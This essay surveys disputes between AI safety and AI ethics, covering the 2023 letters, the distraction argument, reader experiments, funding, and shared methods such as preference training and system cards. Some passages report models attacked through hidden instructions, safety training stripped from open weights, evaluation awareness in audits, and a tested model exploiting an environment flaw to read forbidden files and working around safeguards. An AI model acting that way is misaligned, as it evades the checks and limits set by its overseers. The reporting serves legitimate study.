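Few research papers in either field attack the other, but people in both have quarrelled openly in letters, editorials and magazine essays. Most of these quarrels are about the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harm AI already does. Critics made versions of this argument years before ChatGPT, and it became a public controversy in the spring of 2023.

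### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it, including the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter raised concerns about machines that might outsmart and replace people, and also about propaganda and the automation of jobs. It called for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. Its first footnote cites both *Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

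The citation of their work did not persuade Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023). On 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is among the most important moral priorities, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They wanted rules that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

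Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This was unfair, since its signatories had mentioned propaganda and asked for watermarks and liability. But they were right that it left out some people. They named, among others, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

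On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories came from more than one camp and included Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later measured how rarely safety and ethics papers discuss each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is crucial to deal with the harm people already feel, which the statement itself doesn't mention.

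In June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and thought the warnings helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) calls the editorial's dismissiveness "little short of reckless". Price, a Cambridge philosopher, and Häggström had both signed the pause letter.

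### What extinction might crowd out

It isn't a good answer to the distraction argument to say that people can care about two things at once. Of course they can. The argument is strongest as a claim about limited resources and the people who allocate them, and it covers at least four different things:

- **Public attention.** A newspaper has one front page. People also take an interest in what others are talking about, so a dramatic story can dominate for weeks.
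- **Research money.** A foundation that pays for research on deceptive models can't spend the same money on auditing a welfare agency's software. Students notice which subject has the grants.
- **Regulation.** Legislators have few hours for AI. If they spend them on a law about the most capable models, a landlord can go on rejecting tenants with a crude scoring program that no such law covers.
- **Companies' interests.** An executive may find it more comfortable to testify about superintelligence than about artists' unpaid work. Dealing with a future danger costs little today, while compensating people for present harm could cost a great deal.

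Public concern, funding and law can change independently. The public could stay worried about biased software while foundations moved their money elsewhere, or a law could neglect discrimination although voters cared about it. So an experiment on newspaper readers can't rule out that attention to extinction has drawn funding away from present harms.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each field to accuse the other of taking its attention. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than discrimination, said that discrimination needs urgent attention. The imbalance may reflect well on AI safety researchers, but they also had less reason to complain, since they were getting the headlines in 2023.

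### Eighty million expected deaths

People who defend attention to extinction usually start with the expected number of deaths. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. Very few present harms are on that scale, so it would be strange to call the risk a distraction from them.

Price generalises this into a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit of one in 10 million, about the rate of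 serious accidents in commercial flights. Even at that limit, the expected death toll would be 800.

He concludes that someone who wants to investigate the risk only has to show that it might be real, whereas someone who wants to set it aside has to be extremely sure that it isn't. This seems right, and it is a fair criticism of *Nature*'s editors, who gave no sign of having enough evidence to be that sure.

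The rule can also lead to absurd conclusions. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens you with an unimaginably large harm unless you hand over your wallet. If tiny probabilities always count, you should hand it over. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 per cent or more. But people who are good at building models may not be good at forecasting how those models will affect civilisation, and there is no record of past extinctions to check the forecasts against. Price grants that the shuttle's engineers had clearer expertise, since they had designed the part they were worried about.

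Even if we accept the 1 per cent, how a foundation should spend $10 million depends on how much difference the money would make. Alignment research that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent, would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but a reduction of one in ten billion would save less than one. Suppose the same $10 million, spent on correcting hospital software, would save 50 people. The alignment research is then the better choice only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 160 million, and nobody knows how to measure whether a research project has done that.

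Counting deaths also leaves out much of what AI ethics is about. A man arrested because of a faulty face match does not appear in the count, but he has a complaint against somebody even if something else might kill more people. People can think that governments owe him a remedy without thinking that his arrest is worse than a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

However, the attack on longtermism doesn't apply to the expected-loss argument, whose figure of 80 million includes only people alive now. Longtermists also count people who might live in the future, which makes the loss vastly larger.

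### A larger pool

Häggström points out that the total amount of attention may not be fixed. Stories about AI safety could convince people that the effects of AI matter in general, and some of the new interest could go to ethics.

Ethics can lose part of its share of attention to safety and still get more attention than before, if the total grows enough. Suppose ethics gets 60 per cent of 100 units of attention. Then extinction becomes news, the total grows to 150 units, and the share of ethics falls to 45 per cent. Ethics now gets 67.5 units, up from 60. At that share, the total has to grow by more than a third for ethics to gain. If it had grown only to 120 units, ethics would have dropped to 54.

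Some of the resources devoted to AI can more plausibly grow than others. Newspapers can print more about AI and less about other subjects, and new donors can appear. But a parliamentary committee with ten days for an AI bill gets no more time until at least the next session.

Safety research seems to have added to the total of published work more than it drew researchers away from ethics. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers multiplied while ethics papers kept roughly the same share of a growing total. If safety had been taking researchers from ethics on a large scale, the ethics share should have fallen. But a count of papers can't rule out that the ethics share would have risen without the competition.

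### Experiments on readers

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In the first half of 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

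Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a figure below 0.05 as statistically significant.

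| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
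| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but not consistently less worried about present harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. Only one result favours the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. After adjustment for multiple testing, it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it chance alone would make three or four look significant.

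The paper's title is stronger than these numbers justify. A large distraction effect now looks unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says only that talk of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiment also differs from the situation the complaint describes. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could raise all their ratings at once, but a person with limited attention can't give more of it to every danger. The control group read nothing, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction probably drops another story to make room for it. Ratings given minutes after reading five headlines also can't show the effect of three years of such headlines, let alone any effect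 on budgets or legislation.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion as Hoes and Gilardi's. According to Häggström, Friedrich found in 2023 that people became more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics after reading about AI safety.

Warnings about extinction may not hold enough public attention to draw much of it away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the publicity of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were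 near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want public pressure for rules to prevent it. They advise others who share this aim to talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. This nearly reverses the distraction argument, since present harms would get attention as a way to prevent future ones. The advice may not reassure people in AI ethics, because Trippenbach and colleagues list bias among the subjects that can seem abstract to the public. A campaign about children and jobs could draw attention away from discrimination as easily as one about extinction.

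### Money and laws

Evidence about resources is much thinner. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked at what happened to AI ethics in 2023 as extinction became news. Most of his indicators went up. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before, and people searched more for "algorithmic bias". When Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally, most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to reduce attention to copyright slightly and increase attention to the Algorithmic Justice League slightly.

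Grants rose too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These figures make it hard to believe that the letters of 2023 did immediate damage to AI ethics. But ChatGPT had just made everything to do with AI more popular, so ethics could have gained a lot and still received less than it would have without the letters. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so any effect on their funding might have appeared later. No study seems to have tracked foundations' budgets since then to see whether money for safety replaced money for ethics or came from somewhere else, such as global health.

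The policy record in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risks were about subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said this was because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

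That is a reasonable division of labour if the other bodies do the work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the summit, later dropped bias and privacy on similar grounds. This is probably the clearest case of present harms losing a place on an official agenda to more extreme ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators passed fewer or weaker rules on discrimination because they were thinking about extinction. This would be hard to measure without knowing what they would have passed otherwise.

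### Is it a sales pitch?

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that AI companies warn of extinction because a machine powerful enough to destroy everybody sounds worth an enormous investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on the public.

Alexander thinks such accusations are plainly false. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, who has worked on AI for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "PR stunt" theory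 was demonstrably false. He accepted that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but not that they are harmless, because a sincere warning can attract investors just as well as a cynical one. The complaint is stronger when it is about the warnings' effects and doesn't assume a deliberate plot.

Critics also disagree about what the companies are trying to achieve. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doom weakened the case for regulation. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, complains that large companies want regulation because expensive rules would keep out smaller competitors. Both could be true of a company that welcomed licences for future models but resisted liability for present ones. But a critic who accepts both explanations should say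 what company behaviour would count against them.

Critics of the focus on extinction can also have self-interested motives. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and in November 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. A company that wants to release powerful models without special restrictions has an obvious reason to call extinction a distraction. That motive doesn't refute the distraction argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute the case for worrying about extinction.

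### TESCREAL, and a quarrel inside AI safety

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a more ambitious theory about where the warnings come from. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) explains that it stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence to transform the world, and cosmists hope that intelligent life will spread through space. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can.

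In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements inherited twentieth-century eugenics' ambition to perfect humanity and gave rise to the race to build general-purpose superhuman AI. On this view, people who promise utopia from AI and people who fear extinction from it share most of their assumptions. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems that have specific purposes and that others can test.

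Some of the history supports them. Justen traces the field to the Extropians' mailing list, where a teenage Yudkowsky met people such as Bostrom and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon made the first major investment in DeepMind. Rich donors from the same circles then paid for much of the early safety work. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) notes that Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the institute that later organised the pause letter.

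Defenders of these movements reply that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. The transhumanist James Hughes and a co-author compared it to a conspiracy theory in 2023 and complained that it ignored left-wing futurists. The people it covers do reach opposite conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop its development, while some of his former allies run AI companies. Tracing a movement's origins also can't show that its predictions are false. Hinton and Bengio became worried after careers building neural networks, and one can accept their arguments without wanting to colonise space. The critique is more useful for explaining who had the money and standing to make extinction a priority, and why that group included so few of the people harmed by biased systems.

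In September 2026, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, made an accusation much like Gebru and Torres's. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. Hendrycks thinks some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

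*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an effective altruist's reply, argues that welcoming happy machines as humanity's successors would be a poor reason to rush, because a misaligned superintelligence would not try to produce well-being for itself or anybody else. Anyone who wants such successors has to solve the alignment problem first. The reply also criticises "eigenism", the moral theory that Hendrycks defends, for apparently giving a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

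The reply shows that people who want happy AI successors can be cautious, but not that all of them are. A person who would accept human extinction in exchange for such successors will tolerate more risk than a person who wouldn't, even if both work on alignment.

### Accelerationists, populists and "normal technology"

AI safety and AI ethics also share opponents. One is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which appeared on Twitter in late 2022. Its supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible and regard catastrophic risk as a fantasy. Justen reports that they fear that governments will use regulation to gain Orwellian powers and that big companies will use "safety" to suppress small ones.

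Accelerationists also make an expected-loss argument, because delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's pause would mean six million more deaths. By the same arithmetic as before, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. So the accelerationists' conclusion depends on a very low estimate of the risk, or on doubt that a pause would reduce it.

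In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject visions of both utopia and doom. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They had made the distraction argument in 2023, writing that the pause letter drew attention from "the real issues", according to Semafor.

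The table is a rough guide to these groups, based mainly on Justen's account. Individuals vary a lot.

| Group | On extinction | On present harms | On new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | A serious possibility | Increasingly part of the case against the companies | Wants them; some want to halt development |
| AI ethics and the wider left | Speculative, and often hype | The main concern, now including energy, water and copyright | Wants them |
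| Accelerationists and the "Tech Right" | A fantasy | Less important than the cost of delay | Opposes them |
| Trump's populist supporters | Rarely the main concern | Jobs, children, family and religion | Wants states free to make them |
| "Normal technology" | No superintelligence is imminent | The real issues | Wants moderate ones |

By 2025 the accelerationists' ideas had reached the White House through what Justen calls the Tech Right, investors and officials who support Trump and oppose regulation. That July they pushed Congress to penalise states that regulate AI. The populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren opposed the plan, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Many of those laws deal with present harms, so people in AI ethics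 have probably had more to fear recently from accelerationists than from anyone worried about extinction.

None of the heads of the biggest AI companies signed the pause letter in 2023, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

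Effective altruism has meanwhile gained opponents on the right. Mathur reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the Pentagon posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Some writers on the left no longer treat catastrophe and corporate power as competing concerns. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is one of them, and that ruthless private companies shouldn't have so much power over the future. Gebru and colleagues could have agreed with most of this argument in 2023.

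## Shared methods, conflicting safeguards and attempts to join the fields

Researchers who publicly disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI often use the same techniques. One may want to stop a chatbot from deceiving its developers, while another may want to stop it from insulting immigrants. Both may examine the chatbot's internal workings, pay people to compare its answers, or ask outsiders to try to provoke the unwanted behavior.

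### Four techniques that both fields use

Developers teach chatbots how to behave largely by training them on human preferences. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which a language model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

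The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how people will choose between two answers, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the formula fits best when A scores about 1.4 points more than B. A language model trained hard to get high scores will then give answer A almost every time, although a fifth of the people preferred B.

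AI safety researchers use this method to make a system do what its users and developers intend, so they mostly treat disagreement among the contractors as a nuisance. AI ethics researchers are more likely to ask who the contractors were. OpenAI's were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Their model showed less bias than one trained on rules written by Anthropic, and was no worse at language or mathematics. The study used a safety technique to answer an ethical question, though only for Americans. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields meet most directly on this subject.

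Researchers in both fields also try to explain what models do, but for different people. Safety researchers want to detect behaviour that a model's answers don't reveal. Anthropic's researchers, for example, check whether a model's internal activity shows that it is treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was connected to something the model did in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how far to discount the audit.

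A loan applicant whom a bank has rejected needs a different kind of explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that the bank should tell her what would have changed the decision, for instance an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. She can then correct the figure, dispute the rule or try to earn more. This explanation is practical for her because the bank can give it without knowing how the model works internally, but for the same reason it is nearly useless to someone looking for a model's hidden goals.

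The safety researchers' approach can still help job applicants who face discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions didn't reliably stop language models from discriminating between applicants. They also located the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 per cent in every test, and usually below 1 per cent.

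Red-teaming differs between the fields mainly in who does it. A developer testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon needs a few people who know how to make one, because few others could judge the answers. When the test is whether the model insults people or gives them bad advice, it helps to have many people from different backgrounds, who might ask questions that a virologist would never think of. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave at a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in an exercise Chowdhury helped organise. Some tried to extract a hidden credit card number, while others tried to get the chatbot to make discriminatory claims.

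Researchers in both fields rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but also doubt them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. They also cite safety research on probes, which are small programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Some probes may only detect whether the sentence contains a word such as "not".

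In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes the more radical criticism that benchmarks help to create what they are meant to record, and that a single score hides whose values a model expresses. She would rather compare a model's answers with the range of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. Her argument seems right for questions such as whether abortion is ever justifiable, where marking one answer correct would be a moral choice. It is less convincing for many tests of capability, such as whether a program can break into a computer, because they have a factual answer.

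### One system card

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic released their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table sorts some of the card's contents by agenda. Anthropic doesn't use these categories, and some items could go in more than one.

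| Agenda | Test or subject | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 is notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| AI safety | Virology questions with images | 0.58, compared with 0.22 for human experts |
| AI safety | Hidden instructions in material that the model reads | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases |
| AI safety | Monitoring of the model's use inside the company | It worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
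| AI ethics | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 100% correct when the answer was unknowable, 89.9% when it was given |
| AI ethics | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides | 98.3% even-handed |
| AI ethics | Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% appropriate without Anthropic's usual instructions, 94% with them |
| Responsible AI | Legal compliance | A framework for Californian and European rules; no score |
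| Responsible AI | Treatment of contract workers | Standards for pay and wellbeing; no score |

The stereotype test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, includes a story about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. In one version the story gives no clue, and the model should say that it can't tell. In the other, the 22-year-old can't remember people's names. When the story gave the answer, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to avoid naming the right person when that would confirm a stereotype. This might matter to an employer or doctor using the model, since excessive caution can also produce wrong answers.

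Based on the safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as past its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for new ones, and added filters. Experts who tried to plan biological attacks with the model gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, meaning it would save an expert significant time.

The figures on self-harm illustrate a problem for responsible AI. The 94 per cent applies to Anthropic's own app, which includes written instructions for handling such conversations. A company that rents the model and adds no instructions gets closer to 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 14 points. Anthropic encourages these companies to add their own safeguards. Whether someone in distress gets an appropriate answer could therefore depend on a product manager at another firm, who may not have read the relevant page of the system card (p. 68).

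Most of the tests were Anthropic's own, and another Claude model graded the political test. But an outside partner noticed the model being tested exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and admitted that its internal evaluations hadn't caught it.

The alignment assessment takes up 49 pages, the section on the model's own welfare 27, and the section on bias and integrity seven. Page counts are a crude measure, because a familiar test needs less explanation than a new one. But the bias section covers only politics, elections and the stereotype questions. It doesn't test whether the model serves people worse if they speak a different dialect, although other researchers have found that some safety measures cause this.

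### Filters that penalise a dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some words that are ordinary among its speakers can look offensive to outsiders, and software trained on outsiders' opinions can classify them as offensive.

Maarten Sap and colleagues tested such software in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They trained a classifier on a widely used collection of tweets that people had labelled as offensive, hateful or neither. The classifier wrongly labelled 46 per cent of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in English associated with white users. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical tool, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

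Cruder filters have done similar damage. To make a clean collection of web pages for training language models, Google discarded every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, found that the list had removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. A model trained on the remaining pages would have fewer examples of African American English to learn from and would probably handle it worse.

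Alignment training can have the same fault. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues gave reward models pairs of answers in African American English and in mainstream white English. The models predicted people's preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately for the African American English texts, and often scored answers in that dialect lower. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American English. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

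Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that preference training can also make prejudice harder to see. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, they gave language models statements in African American or standard English and asked for a verdict on the speaker in an imaginary trial. The models convicted 69 per cent of the African American English speakers and 62 per cent of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 28 per cent of the first group and 23 per cent of the second. Models trained on human preferences said more flattering things about Black people when asked directly but remained prejudiced against the dialect, so a developer who only asked directly would have concluded that the training had worked.

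These studies tested older models, and newer ones may do better. The conflict also looks partly avoidable. Labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect each tweet was probably in. A developer who wants to block abuse without silencing a group can hire labellers who know the dialect and publish separate error rates for its speakers.

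### Conflicts that better labels won't fix

Other conflicts are mathematical. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2021), by Badih Ghazi and colleagues, studies one between robustness and privacy. Suppose a hospital wants a program that uses a patient's measurements to decide whether a tumour is dangerous. The program is robust if a tiny change to the measurements can't reverse its answer. It is private if its behaviour would be almost the same whether or not any particular patient's record was in the training data. Robustness is typically a safety concern, while privacy is a more typical concern in AI ethics.

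If each patient is a point, a tumour classifier can be a flat boundary between the dangerous cases and the harmless ones. Robustness requires the boundary to stay well away from the points on both sides. Designers usually protect privacy by adding random noise during training, which shifts the boundary. The shift may not matter much with two measurements per patient, but with thousands, small errors in many directions add up.

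Ghazi and colleagues proved that getting both robustness and privacy is harder than getting either alone. If a clear gap separates the two kinds of tumour, the number of patients a hospital needs for either property alone doesn't grow with the number of measurements. The number it needs for both does. The proof covers only simple programs with flat boundaries, and a hospital with enough records can still have both. But a small hospital may have to choose, and that choice shouldn't be left to whichever specialist writes the software.

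Safety measures can also interfere with one another. When Anthropic's filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, and made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without extra protection, 57 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the filter sent it the most suspicious requests, but a measure against hackers may have made the agent easier to hijack. An additional filter reduced the success rate to 13 per cent.

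Few people study such effects across the two fields. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the divide dealt with robustness to attack.

### Open weights

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make it work. Users can run the model on their own computers, study it and change it. The developer can't take it back or see what users do with it.

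Many people in AI safety fear the open release of model weights because safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a model could give instructions for making a nerve agent but has been trained to refuse, that training offers little protection once a terrorist has the weights.

Many people in AI ethics worry more about only a few companies controlling the best models. A school or hospital that depends on a rented model has no good options if the owner raises the price or withdraws it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that open weights are probably essential protection against "a reversal in corporate strategy". They also quote Varshney, who warns that expensive access to models may be a form of colonialism. Outside auditors also need access to a model's internals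 for some of their work.

The disagreement doesn't follow the boundary between the fields very closely. Safety researchers use open models for much of their interpretability work. People in AI ethics also have good reason to fear misuse, since open image generators have made it easy to produce sexual pictures of real women and children. Almost anyone would worry about a small group having sole control of a very powerful system.

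*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This test is sensible for a single release but works less well for a long series. The tenth model may be only slightly more dangerous than the ninth, even if it is much more dangerous than the first.

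Developers can also choose options between complete openness and complete secrecy, such as releasing a small version first, giving vetted researchers early access, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model remained bad at the subject even after considerable retraining by simulated attackers. It could still use such information if somebody supplied it in a prompt. Filtering might allow schools and hospitals to have their own models at less risk, but developers would have to check what else the filter removed, since the filtering of Google's collection also removed text in African American English.

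### Harms that accumulate

Some writers want to join the agendas' theories as well as their methods. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts the familiar story of a sudden takeover, which she calls decisive risk, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI causes many harms that societies can survive one at a time, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, unemployment and violations of rights.
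2. These harms make one another worse. For example, people who have seen many fake videos may not believe a genuine warning about an attack.
3. Courts, governments, markets and the press gradually become less able to repair the damage.
4. A shock arrives, such as an attack on power grids, that a healthier society would have absorbed.
5. One failure leads to others until civilisation collapses and can't recover.

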